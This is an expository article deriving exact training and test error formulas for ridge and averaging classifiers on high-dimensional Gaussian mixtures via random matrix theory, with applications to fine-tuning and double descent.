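# Exact error formulas for high-dimensional Gaussian mixture classification, and what they say about fine-tuning

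## What is a Gaussian mixture, and why does it behave differently in high dimension?

A Gaussian mixture is a model of data in which each observation belongs to one of several clouds, each with a centre and bell-shaped random scatter around it. Statisticians have long used the two-cloud version to study classification, which means deciding which group a new observation belongs to. For most learning methods, theory gives only bounds on the error rate. For simple methods on a Gaussian mixture with many features and many training examples, random matrix theory (the study of large matrices with random entries) gives a formula for the error rate itself. Researchers have since extended this calculation to fine-tuning, where training for a new task starts from an existing model. In that setting, the formula also gives the weight that the old model should get.

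### Classifiers and their errors

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an observation by its own weight and adds up the products. It predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Training error is the fraction of mistakes on the examples used to choose the weights. Test error is the fraction of mistakes on new observations from the same population, and accuracy is one minus the error.

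Pre-training fits a model to a large dataset, called the source. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pre-trained weights on a second dataset, called the target, which is usually much smaller and comes from the task that users care about. The source task may differ from the target task.

### The two-class mixture

Write p for the number of features and n for the number of training examples. Example i is a list of p numbers, xᵢ, with a label yᵢ that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two-class mixture generates it as

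xᵢ = yᵢ μ + zᵢ

where μ is a fixed vector and zᵢ is noise, meaning p independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. One cloud therefore sits at +μ and the other at −μ. El Firdoussi, Chayti and colleagues (2025), in *α-Lora*, use this model for both the source and the target data in a study of fine-tuning. They point out that symmetric centres cost no generality: one can subtract the midpoint of any two centres from every observation, and μ is then half the difference between them. The assumption about the noise is a heavier one. It makes every feature equally noisy and rules out correlation between features within a class, and whether real features come near this is a separate question.

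We can remove the labels from the problem by multiplying each observation by its label, which gives sᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. The signal part becomes yᵢ²μ = μ because yᵢ² = 1, and the noise part yᵢzᵢ has the same distribution as zᵢ because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero. The two clouds therefore merge into a single cloud around μ. A classifier with weight vector w gets example i right exactly when w·sᵢ is positive, so the task is to find a direction w in which most of this cloud lies on the positive side.

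The accuracy of any fixed w follows at once. For a new signed point s, the score w·s is a Gaussian number with mean w·μ and variance ‖w‖². It is positive with probability

accuracy = Φ(w·μ / ‖w‖) = Φ(‖μ‖ cos θ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and θ is the angle between w and μ. Only the direction of w matters, and the best direction is μ itself, which gives Φ(‖μ‖). A curved boundary cannot improve on this. As Balakrishnan (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, sets out, the best rule for two equally likely classes picks the class under which the observation has the higher density. With equal round clouds that is the class with the nearer centre, and the boundary between "nearer to one" and "nearer to the other" is flat.

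The difficulty of the problem therefore depends only on the length ‖μ‖, called the signal strength. This is half the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The best possible accuracy is 84.1% at a signal strength of 1 and 97.7% at a signal strength of 2.

### Two meanings of "a lot of data"

Textbook statistics holds p fixed and lets n grow without limit. Averages then converge to the quantities they estimate, every sensible method finds the direction of μ, and test accuracy tends to Φ(‖μ‖). This limit is a good approximation with ten features and ten thousand examples, but a poor one with a thousand of each.

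The proportional regime is the limit in which p and n grow together while the ratio p/n tends to a fixed number η. Balakrishnan gives the usual justification for asymptotics, which is that a limit often gives a precise prediction where a finite-sample argument gives only an inequality, as with the central limit theorem compared with a tail bound. The predictions are also accurate at moderate sizes. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, simulated mixtures with nine classes and 300 features, and their limiting formulas matched the simulated errors almost exactly. Dobriban and Wager, in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, found the same for regularised classifiers with about a thousand features in one experiment and 500 training examples in another.

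El Firdoussi and colleagues assume that the signal strength ‖μ‖ stays bounded as p grows, because a growing ‖μ‖ would make the problem trivial and a vanishing one would make it impossible. Each feature therefore carries very little information. If p = 1000, ‖μ‖ = 2 and the signal is spread evenly, each coordinate of μ is about 0.063, and a classifier using a single feature would be right 52.5% of the time. Using all 1000 features can raise this to 97.7%, but that requires knowing every coordinate of μ. A noise vector in 1000 dimensions has length about 32, while the two centres are 4 apart, so observations lie far from both centres and only slightly nearer to one of them.

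### Averaging the signed points

The simplest way to estimate μ is to average the signed points:

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + e

The error e has p independent entries, each with variance 1/n, so its squared length is close to p/n. In the textbook limit, where p is fixed as n grows, this goes to zero. In the proportional regime it tends to η, because the number of coordinates to estimate grows in proportion to the number of examples.

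The accuracy now needs only two quantities. The inner product e·μ has variance ‖μ‖²/n, which vanishes, so w·μ tends to ‖μ‖². The squared length ‖w‖² tends to ‖μ‖² + η, the signal plus the accumulated noise. Substituting both into the accuracy formula gives

test accuracy = Φ( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + η) )

With ‖μ‖ = 2 and as many features as examples, this is Φ(4/√5), or 96.3%. With ten times as many features as examples, it is Φ(4/√14), or about 86%. The estimated direction is 27 degrees away from μ in the first case and 58 degrees in the second.

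Training accuracy differs from test accuracy because each training point sᵢ contributes sᵢ/n to the average. The inner product of sᵢ with this contribution is ‖sᵢ‖²/n, which tends to η. The rest of the average is independent of sᵢ, so its inner product with sᵢ is distributed as it would be for a fresh point. The training score therefore has mean and variance both equal to ‖μ‖² + η, and the training accuracy is Φ(√(‖μ‖² + η)). Having more features per example raises training accuracy while lowering test accuracy.

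| p/n | Training accuracy, ‖μ‖ = 2 | Test accuracy, ‖μ‖ = 2 | Test accuracy, ‖μ‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.9% | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 65.3% | 54.0% |
| Best possible | | 97.7% | 84.1% |

As p/n grows, accuracy falls sooner when the signal is weak. At p = n, the classifier's accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points below the best possible when ‖μ‖ = 2 and eight points below when ‖μ‖ = 1.

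The test formula is an old one. Dobriban and Wager report two attributions for it, one to Raudys in 1967 and the other to unpublished work by Kolmogorov in the same year. Balakrishnan states it in a different notation, and his version agrees once one reads his ratio as features per example of a single class. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive a general version for unequal classes and arbitrary centres, which also reduces to the formula above. (Their printed special case for two opposite centres has the square root in the wrong place. With unlimited data it would give an accuracy of Φ(1) at every signal strength.)

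Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that averaging is Bayes-optimal when the classes are balanced and the centres are themselves random Gaussian vectors, so that their directions are not known in advance; the two-class case was already in the literature. No method that uses only the n examples has a lower limiting error on average. Accuracy drops from 97.7% to 86% at p = 10n because the examples contain too little information about μ, and recovering the lost accuracy requires information from outside the dataset. A classifier from an earlier, related task is one source of such information, which is why the mixture is a natural model for studying fine-tuning.

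### Pure noise does not look round

Averaging does so well here partly because it assumes the noise has identity covariance, which is true in this model. With real data we would not know the covariance, so least squares and many other standard methods correct for correlations between features, in effect by estimating the data's covariance matrix and inverting it. In high dimension this estimate is poor even when the features are uncorrelated.

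Let z₁, …, zₙ be vectors of pure noise, with no classes, and let S = (1/n) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ be their sample covariance matrix. The true covariance is the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal 1 because the noise has the same variance in every direction. With p fixed and n growing, S converges to the identity. In the proportional regime, every entry of S still converges to the matching entry of the identity, but the eigenvalues of S do not converge to 1. *Signal Processing in Large Systems* (2011) uses this fact to motivate the subject.

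Each entry of S is off by roughly 1/√n, so the squared errors of its p² entries add up to about p²/n. This total also equals the sum of the squared distances of the p eigenvalues from 1, so the average squared distance is about p/n. The typical eigenvalue therefore misses 1 by about √(p/n) = √η. If p grows in proportion to n, this error stays the same size even as the error in each entry shrinks.

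The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the full distribution. As p and n grow with p/n tending to η, the eigenvalues of S fill the interval between the edges

λ₋ = (1 − √η)² and λ₊ = (1 + √η)²

with density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πηλ)

If p exceeds n, the n vectors span at most n of the p dimensions, so a share 1 − 1/η of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The rest lie between the same two edges. As η goes to 0, the interval between those edges shrinks to the point 1, which is the textbook answer.

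Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate the law with p = 500 and n = 1000, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and edges at 0.09 and 2.91. A histogram of the eigenvalues of one simulated matrix closely follows the predicted curve, with many eigenvalues well above 1 and many well below. They warn that an analyst could easily conclude from such a spectrum that the data have a few dominant directions, even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

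Inverting S makes matters worse. It multiplies a direction with eigenvalue 0.09 by nearly 12 and one with eigenvalue 2.91 by about a third, a 34-fold difference between directions that are in fact alike. Thrampoulidis and colleagues calculated the effect for plain least squares on balanced classes with orthogonal centres of equal length. The quantity that determines accuracy, which plays the role of ‖μ‖²/√(‖μ‖² + η) above, is √(1 − η) times its value under averaging. That factor is 0.71 at p/n = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches n, where the lower edge reaches zero and the inverse diverges. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue before inversion. The resulting inverse is the resolvent, the main object of the theory.

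The spread of noise eigenvalues can also hide the classes. Bandeira and colleagues study noise with variance 1 + β along one direction and 1 along all others. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance separates from the Marchenko–Pastur interval only if β exceeds √η. Unlabeled data from the mixture behave the same way, with β = ‖μ‖². For ‖μ‖ = 2 and η = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue settles near 5.6, well above the interval's upper edge at 2.91. When the signal is weak and the sample is small, no eigenvalue stands out from the noise.

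Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur, two mathematicians in Soviet Ukraine, published the law in 1967. John Wishart had already introduced random matrices to statistics for estimating covariance matrices, and Eugene Wigner had used them to model the energy levels of heavy nuclei. Dobriban and Wager credit Marchenko and Pastur with the proportional framework, which researchers in wireless communications and high-dimensional statistics later adopted.

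### Why fine-tuning data fall in this regime

A pre-trained model has a fixed number of features, chosen for the large source dataset. The target dataset contains only the labelled examples someone could collect for the new task, which may be few. The ratio p/n can therefore be modest for the source and very large for the target, even though the features are the same.

In one illustration, El Firdoussi and colleagues use p = 1000 features, N = 5000 source examples and n = 40 target examples, with a signal strength of 0.8 in both tasks. The source ratio η̃ = p/N is 0.2 and the target ratio η = p/n is 25. At η = 25, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts 960 of the 1000 noise eigenvalues at zero and the other 40 between 16 and 36. No eigenvalue reveals the class direction, because 0.8² = 0.64 is far below the threshold of √25 = 5. The best possible accuracy is 78.8% in either task. The formula for averaging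 gives 75.8% on the source task with its 5000 examples and 55.0% on the target task with its 40.

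## How does random matrix theory replace a random matrix with a formula?

Averaging the signed points uses no covariance matrix, so its accuracy took only a few lines of algebra to find. Ridge classification does use one, so its accuracy depends on a p × p random matrix whose eigenvalues stay spread out in the proportional regime, however much data there is. An error formula still exists because accuracy depends on this matrix only through a few numbers, whose limits can be calculated.

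### The resolvent

A ridge classifier is the weight vector w that minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + γ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the labels +1 and −1. The second, with γ > 0, penalises long weight vectors. Setting the gradient to zero gives a linear system whose solution is

w = Q · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where Q = (S + γI)⁻¹ and S = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The matrix Q is the resolvent of S, which most authors write as (S − zI)⁻¹ for a complex number z. Ridge is the case z = −γ. The vector to the right of Q is the average of the signed points, so a ridge classifier is the averaging classifier multiplied by Q. If γ is very large, Q is close to I/γ and ridge gives nearly the same direction as averaging. El Firdoussi and colleagues show that Q also multiplies the pre-trained weights when someone fine-tunes a linear classifier with a ridge penalty.

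Test accuracy is Φ(w·μ/‖w‖). Substituting the ridge solution for w gives w·μ the form a·Qb and ‖w‖² the form a·Q²b. Evaluating these inner products also produces traces of Q and Q².

### Numbers that settle inside a matrix that does not

We first consider pure noise, with no classes. Q has the same eigenvectors as S, and an eigenvalue λ of S becomes 1/(λ + γ) in Q. With η = 1 and γ = 1, the eigenvalues of S follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and fill the interval from 0 to 4, so those of Q fill the interval from 0.2 to 1. They stay spread over this interval however large p and n become.

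For any unit vector u, u·Qu is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of Q, where the weights are the squared components of u along the eigenvectors. If we fix u before drawing the data, the weights spread almost evenly across the p eigenvectors because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so u·Qu approaches the plain average of the eigenvalues, which is 0.618 in this case. For two perpendicular fixed vectors u and v, u·Qv tends to zero.

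Each entry of Q is an inner product of this kind, with coordinate vectors for u and v, so it converges too. Q and S as whole matrices do not converge in operator norm, which measures the largest error over all directions. Couillet and Liao argue in *Random Matrix Methods for Machine Learning* that this is the error that matters for most machine learning. Between S and the identity, it tends to η + 2√η, which is 3 at p = n and still 0.21 with a hundred examples per feature. The convergence of u·Qu also fails when u is chosen after looking at the data. For example, the top eigenvector of S gives u·Qu = 0.2 instead of 0.618.

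Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, compare this with an ordinary random vector. A vector of p independent standard Gaussian numbers lies far from its mean, at a distance of about √p, but the average of its coordinates is within about 1/√p of zero.

A deterministic equivalent of Q is a non-random matrix Q̄ that gives the same answers to these scalar measurements. For every fixed matrix A of bounded operator norm, and all fixed vectors a and b of bounded length,

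(1/p) tr A(Q − Q̄) → 0 and a·(Q − Q̄)b → 0

For pure noise Q̄ is mI, where m is the limit of (1/p) tr Q.

The standard reference is *Deterministic equivalents for certain functionals of large random matrices* (Hachem, Loubaton and Najim, 2007), which was motivated by the capacity of wireless links with many antennas. It studies a random matrix whose entries have unequal variances, plus an arbitrary fixed part. The eigenvalue distribution of such a matrix may have no limit as the matrix grows, but a deterministic equivalent can still approximate it at each large size. The expected value of Q is also non-random, but calculating it takes simulation, whereas the paper's deterministic equivalent comes from solving a system of equations. The paper proves that the approximation holds for traces. *On bilinear forms based on the resolvent of large random matrices* (Hachem, Loubaton and colleagues,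 2010) proves the matching result for inner products, which a classifier needs.

### Leaving one example out

To find m, start from the identity (S + γI)Q = I, take the trace and divide by p:

(1/p) tr(SQ) + γ · (1/p) tr Q = 1

The second term tends to γm. The first is a sum over examples, (1/p) Σ (1/n) xᵢ·Qxᵢ. Each summand would be easy to evaluate if xᵢ and Q were independent, but Q depends on xᵢ.

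So remove it. Let Q₋ᵢ be the resolvent built from every example except the i-th, so that Q⁻¹ = Q₋ᵢ⁻¹ + (1/n) xᵢxᵢᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after the addition of a rank-one matrix, gives

Qxᵢ = Q₋ᵢxᵢ / (1 + qᵢ), where qᵢ = (1/n) xᵢ·Q₋ᵢxᵢ

and therefore (1/n) xᵢ·Qxᵢ = qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ).

The vector and the matrix in qᵢ are independent, so for Gaussian noise qᵢ has mean (1/n) tr Q₋ᵢ and variance (2/n²) tr Q₋ᵢ². No eigenvalue of Q₋ᵢ exceeds 1/γ, so the variance is at most 2p/(n²γ²), which vanishes as p and n grow together. The 2010 paper on bilinear forms traces this lemma back to Marchenko and Pastur. Putting the missing example back changes the trace of the resolvent by at most 1/γ, a bound quoted in Liao's lecture slides, *Random Matrix Theory for Modern Machine Learning* (2024). This change vanishes as n grows once the trace is divided by n.

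Every qᵢ therefore tends to the same number, (p/n)m = ηm. The n equal summands add up to (n/p) · ηm/(1 + ηm) = m/(1 + ηm), and the trace identity becomes m/(1 + ηm) + γm = 1, or

1/m = γ + 1/(1 + ηm)

Strictly, this shows that any limit of (1/p) tr Q must satisfy the equation. Since the equation has only one positive solution, the limit exists and equals that solution.

With η = γ = 1, the equation reduces to m² + m − 1 = 0, so m = (√5 − 1)/2 = 0.618. In a sample with p = n = 1000, a single qᵢ has a standard deviation of about 0.03 around this value. Leaving the example in gives (1/n) xᵢ·Qxᵢ, which tends to 0.618/1.618 = 0.382 instead.

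Replacing S with the true covariance Σ gives (Σ + γI)⁻¹, but for pure noise with γ = 1 this yields 0.5, which is too low. The eigenvalues of S average to 1, but 1/(λ + γ) is convex in λ, so spreading the eigenvalues out raises the average of the inverses. *Concentration of Measure and Large Random Matrices* (2018) replaces Σ in this formula with a different matrix.

### The number δ

The product ηm, the common limit of the qᵢ, appears so often that it has its own symbol, δ. Substituting m = δ/η into the equation for m gives the quadratic γδ² + (γ + 1 − η)δ − η = 0. Its two roots have a negative product, −η/γ, so exactly one is positive:

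δ = [ η − γ − 1 + √((η − γ − 1)² + 4ηγ) ] / (2γ)

El Firdoussi and colleagues call this quantity δ_Q. The version for the source data uses η̃ and the source penalty in place of η and γ.

Rearranging the equation for m shows what δ does:

m = (1 + δ) / (1 + γ(1 + δ))

This is the inverse one would get from the true covariance I with a ridge penalty of γ(1 + δ) instead of γ, apart from an overall factor of 1 + δ, which does not affect a direction. Noise in the estimated covariance therefore acts like extra regularisation in fixed directions. At η = γ = 1, the effective penalty is 1.618. El Firdoussi and colleagues use γ = 0.1 in the illustration with 1000 features and 40 target examples, which makes δ about 240 and the effective penalty about 24. If p exceeds n, the effective penalty tends to η − 1 as γ goes to zero, so even a fit with almost no penalty behaves like a regularised one.

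### The factor h

The length of w involves Q², and replacing Q² with m²I gives the wrong answer. Let m′ be the limit of (1/p) tr Q². Then m is the mean of the eigenvalues of Q and m′ is the mean of their squares, so m′ − m² is the variance of the eigenvalues, which is positive whenever they are spread out.

The equation for m already contains m′. The derivative of Q with respect to γ is −Q², so m′ = −dm/dγ. (The prime in the notation stands for a derivative in z = −γ. Passing from the limit to its derivative is legitimate because the traces are bounded analytic functions of γ.) Differentiating both sides of 1/m = γ + 1/(1 + ηm) gives

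m′/m² = 1 + ηm′/(1 + ηm)²

Multiplying through by m²/m′, and using m/(1 + δ) = 1/(1 + γ(1 + δ)), gives

h = m²/m′ = 1 − η / (1 + γ(1 + δ))²

At η = γ = 1, the denominator is 2.618² = 6.854 and h = 0.854. Liao and Mahoney give a separate closed form for m′, which equals 0.447 here, and 0.618²/0.447 is also 0.854.

Geometrically, h is the limiting squared cosine of the angle between a fixed vector a and Qa, where Q is the resolvent of pure noise. This holds because a·Qa tends to m‖a‖² and the squared length of Qa tends to m′‖a‖². At h = 0.854 the angle is about 22 degrees. The resolvent rotates a because it corrects for spurious correlations in the noise.

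The limits of h follow from the effective penalty γ(1 + δ). As γ goes to zero, the penalty vanishes when p < n, so h tends to 1 − η. When p > n, the penalty tends to η − 1, so h tends to 1 − η/η² = 1 − 1/η. When p = n, the penalty shrinks like √γ, so h behaves like 2√γ and goes to zero. For large γ, the penalty is also large, and h tends to 1.

| p/n | γ → 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
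| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.854 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.581 | 0.828 | 0.988 |
| 25 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.980 |

For plain least squares with p below n, √h equals √(1 − η), the factor that Thrampoulidis and colleagues found between least squares and averaging. A modest penalty prevents most of the collapse at p = n.

The value of h in the last row is surprisingly high for a dataset with 25 features per example. This is because the zero eigenvalues of S make 96% of the eigenvalues of Q equal to 1/γ, and a matrix with nearly all its eigenvalues equal barely changes the direction of a fixed vector. A high h therefore does not imply an accurate classifier, since with 40 examples the estimate of μ is poor even before it is multiplied by Q.

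### Data with a mean

Real training data contain the classes, so xᵢ = yᵢμ + zᵢ, and the matrix that S estimates is Σ = μμᵀ + I. The leave-one-out argument carries over, this time for the whole matrix. El Firdoussi (2025), in *Effective Fine-tuning via Base Model Rescaling*, a master's thesis, sets it out by looking for an equivalent of the form Q̄ = (M + γI)⁻¹ with M unknown. For any two invertible matrices, the difference of the inverses satisfies

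Q − Q̄ = Q(M − S)Q̄

The term QS is an average of Qxᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples. Leaving out example i turns each of these into Q₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ/(1 + δ), whose expectation is close to Q̄Σ/(1 + δ) because Q₋ᵢ and xᵢ are independent. The difference therefore vanishes, in the sense of fixed inner products, if M = Σ/(1 + δ). That gives

Q̄ = ( (μμᵀ + I)/(1 + δ) + γI )⁻¹

The value of δ is the same as for pure noise. The mean adds variance in one direction out of p, and one direction has no effect on a trace divided by p. Applying Sherman–Morrison to Q̄ itself gives an explicit form:

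Q̄ = m · ( I − μμᵀ / (‖μ‖² + 1 + γ(1 + δ)) )

The matrix multiplies vectors perpendicular to μ by m, as before. It multiplies vectors along μ by (1 + δ)/(‖μ‖² + 1 + γ(1 + δ)), which is smaller because the data vary more in that direction. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and η = γ = 1, the two multipliers are 0.618 and 0.244.

Products of resolvents need the same care as before, since the equivalent of a product is not the product of the equivalents. The variance of a classifier's score on new data involves QΣQ. El Firdoussi and colleagues show that, for any fixed positive semi-definite matrix A,

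E[QAQ] ≈ Q̄AQ̄ + (1/n) tr(ΣQ̄AQ̄)/(1 + δ)² · E[QΣQ]

Setting A = Σ puts the unknown E[QΣQ] on both sides of the equation. Its coefficient on the right is η/(1 + γ(1 + δ))², which equals 1 − h, so solving gives E[QΣQ] ≈ (1/h) Q̄ΣQ̄. This is how h enters the formulas for test error.

### What "almost surely" means at finite size

Theorems of this kind usually guarantee that the error tends to zero almost surely, meaning with probability one, as p and n grow. This does not bound the error at any particular p and n. The theorem would still hold if the approximation were useless at p = 1000 and became good only at p = 10⁹.

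Other results give a rate of convergence. The 2010 paper bounds the mean squared error of an inner product by a constant over n, so the typical error is of order 1/√n. The constant is a polynomial in 1/γ, so the guarantee weakens as the penalty shrinks. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) gives a faster rate of 1/n for normalised traces, and rates in between for test matrices of intermediate rank. One finite-size theorem that Liao presents, for the expected resolvent, requires n to exceed a constant multiple of p, which rules out the usual fine-tuning dataset.

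For pure Gaussian noise, we can calculate the error directly. The eigenvectors of S point in uniformly random directions, so u·Qu has a relative standard deviation of about √(2(1 − h)/(hp)). With η = γ = 1 and p = 1000 this is 1.8%, so u·Qu is 0.618 ± 0.011. With p = 100 the spread is about 0.036. The approximation is least reliable where h is smallest. At p = n = 1000, reducing γ to 0.01 lowers h to 0.18 and raises the relative error to nearly 10%.

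The formulas replace both the resolvent and the average of the signed points with their typical behaviour. With few examples, replacing the average causes the larger error. In the illustration with 40 target examples, averaging has a limiting accuracy of 55.0%. The noise in the average along μ has a standard deviation of 1/√40 = 0.16, compared with a signal of 0.8, so the accuracy varies by about one percentage point from one set of 40 examples to the next. With the 5000 source examples, it varies by about 0.15 points.

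## What are the exact training and test errors of a ridge classifier?

A classifier that averages the signed points loses accuracy only because the average is a noisy estimate of μ. A ridge classifier multiplies the same average by a resolvent, so it also loses accuracy because of noise in the estimated covariance. In the two-class mixture, the two losses appear as separate factors in one formula.

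### Test error

Let s̄ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ be the average of the signed points sᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, so that the ridge classifier is w = Qs̄. We already know that s̄·μ tends to ‖μ‖² and ‖s̄‖² tends to ‖μ‖² + η. We also know how the resolvent of pure noise acts on a vector that does not depend on the noise. These facts do not combine directly, because S depends on s̄. The signs cancel in each product xᵢxᵢᵀ, which leaves

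S = S_c + s̄s̄ᵀ, where S_c = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ

For Gaussian samples, a classical theorem makes the sample mean and the centred covariance S_c independent. The mean μ also drops out of S_c, which therefore has the distribution of a pure-noise covariance matrix with one example fewer. Let Q_c = (S_c + γI)⁻¹. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives

w = Q_c s̄ / (1 + s̄·Q_c s̄)

The denominator is a positive number, so w points along Q_c s̄. Since Q_c is independent of s̄, we can treat s̄ as a fixed vector. Then μ·Q_c s̄ tends to m‖μ‖², and the squared length of Q_c s̄ tends to m′(‖μ‖² + η). Dividing the first by the square root of the second, and using h = m²/m′, gives

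test accuracy = Φ( √h · ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + η) )

This is the averaging formula with one extra factor, √h. As Wang and Jiang (2017) show in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, h also has a closed form that does not involve δ. In our notation it is

h = 2r/(1 + r), where r = √(1 − 4η/(1 + η + γ)²)

They simulated 200 training examples at p/n = 0.5, 1 and 2, and the simulated errors agreed with the formula.

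The ratio ‖μ‖/√(‖μ‖² + η) is the cosine of the angle between μ and s̄, and √h, as before, is the cosine of the angle by which the resolvent turns a fixed vector. The resolvent turns s̄ in a random direction unrelated to μ, so the cosine of the angle between μ and the turned vector is the product of these two cosines. For example, if ‖μ‖ = 2, p/n = 0.5 and the ridge penalty is close to zero, s̄ is 19 degrees from μ, the resolvent turns it by 45 degrees, and the result is 48 degrees from μ.

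Wang and Jiang also calculate how much estimating the mean or the covariance alone raises the error, supposing the other is known. In the same example, the best possible error is 2.3%. Estimating only the mean raises it to 3.0%, estimating only the covariance raises it to 7.9%, and estimating both raises it to 9.1%. Most of the increase comes from the estimated covariance, which makes the classifier correct for correlations that do not exist.

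### Training error

Training error depends on the length of w as well as its direction. The term s̄·Q_c s̄ in the denominator above tends to m(‖μ‖² + η), which equals m‖μ‖² + δ. Substituting this shows that the score w·s of a new signed point is Gaussian with mean M and variance V, where

M = ‖μ‖²/λ, V = (‖μ‖² + η)/(hλ²) and λ = ‖μ‖² + 1 + γ(1 + δ)

Here λ is a fixed number and not an eigenvalue. The ratio M/√V gives back the test accuracy.

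A training point has a different score because it helped to determine w. To see by how much, leave example i out. The identity Qsᵢ = Q₋ᵢsᵢ/(1 + qᵢ) from the previous section gives

sᵢ·w = (gᵢ + qᵢ)/(1 + qᵢ)

where gᵢ is the score that example i would get from a classifier trained on all the other examples. The qᵢ in the numerator comes from the example's own share, sᵢ/n, of the average. This identity is exact. In the limit every qᵢ tends to δ, and gᵢ has the distribution of a fresh score, so

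training score = (fresh score + δ)/(1 + δ)

Training therefore pulls every score towards 1, the value that least squares aims for, and the pull is stronger when δ is larger. The training score is positive when the fresh score exceeds −δ, which gives

training accuracy = Φ( (M + δ)/√V )

The squared losses follow from the same two numbers. The squared error on a new point is (1 − w·s)², with mean (1 − M)² + V. On a training point the gap between the score and 1 is smaller by a factor of 1 + δ, so

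test squared loss = (1 − M)² + V

training squared loss = ((1 − M)² + V)/(1 + δ)²

Take ‖μ‖ = 2 and p/n = 0.5 again, and let γ go to zero. Then δ = η/(1 − η) = 1, λ = 5 and h = 0.5, so M = 0.8 and V = 0.36. Test accuracy is Φ(0.8/0.6), an error of 9.1%, or about one example in 11. Training accuracy is Φ(1.8/0.6) = Φ(3), an error of only 0.13%, or about one example in 740. The test squared loss is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, and the training squared loss is a quarter of that, 0.1.

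The relation between training and fresh scores also lets us estimate the test error without held-out data. With δ = 1, a training point whose score is below 0.5 would have had a negative score if it had been left out, so the fraction of such points estimates the test error. The same correction applied to the squared loss is called generalised cross-validation. It can be computed from the training set because 1/(1 + δ) is the limit of 1 − (1/n) tr(SQ).

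With almost no penalty and p below n, the squared losses reduce to

test: 1/((1 − η)(1 + ‖μ‖²)) and training: (1 − η)/(1 + ‖μ‖²)

As p approaches n, the training loss goes to zero and the test loss goes to infinity.

### Double descent

If we fix p and collect more examples, fitting with a vanishing penalty each time, the test error falls, rises to chance level at p = n, and falls again. This happens because h is 1 − 1/η when p exceeds n and 1 − η when p is below n. This pattern is called double descent. The table gives the errors for ‖μ‖ = 2, where the best possible test error is 2.3%.

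| p/n | Training error, γ → 0 | Test error, γ → 0 | Test error, γ = 0.1 | Test error, γ = 1 | Test error, γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.4% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 11.1% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

When p is above n, least squares can fit every label exactly, and as the penalty goes to zero, the ridge solution approaches the shortest weight vector that does so, which lies in the span of the training examples. When n is much smaller than p, the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, the nonzero eigenvalues of S are all far from zero, and inverting them does little harm. Each further example adds a direction to the span, and as n approaches p, the sample has almost no variance in some of these directions. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue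 is near the lower Marchenko–Pastur edge, which is 4.7 at p = 10n, 0.17 at p = 2n and 0.002 at p = 1.1n. Inversion amplifies the noise in these low-variance directions, and near p = n this noise determines the direction of w. Once n is well above p, the small eigenvalues move away from zero again.

As the number of examples n grows, the test error of least squares first reaches a local minimum at p/n = 1 + √(1 + ‖μ‖²), which is 3.24 for ‖μ‖ = 2. With 1000 features, this minimum is 10.8%, at 309 examples. With more examples, the error stays above 10.8% until n is about 1770.

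If we instead fix n and ‖μ‖ and add features, we move along the same curve in the other direction. Error rises to 50%, falls to 10.8%, then rises again. The second descent never goes below the error at small p/n, so in this model there is no reason to add features that bring no signal.

The peak at p = n was known in pattern recognition long before the term double descent. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates the first observation to 1989, for the pseudo-Fisher discriminant, which is least squares with the minimum-norm exact solution. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Opper and colleagues with the first theoretical results and Duin with the first such curves on real data. Raudys and Duin then split an approximate learning curve into terms with opposite effects on the error. According to *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016),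 the term that raises the error comes from the smallest eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate and have a large effect on the pseudo-inverse.

Even a very small penalty lowers the peak. At p = n, setting γ = 0.01 reduces the error from 50% to 22%. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) also lists regularisation as a way to avoid peaking in the pseudo-Fisher discriminant.

### Why an unlimited penalty is best here

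In every row of the table, the error falls as the penalty grows. The formula shows that this always happens, because the penalty affects test accuracy only through h, and both r and h increase with γ and tend to 1. Dobriban and Wager remark that the best penalty therefore doesn't depend on the signal strength. The best choice is always to let γ go to infinity, which amounts to averaging.

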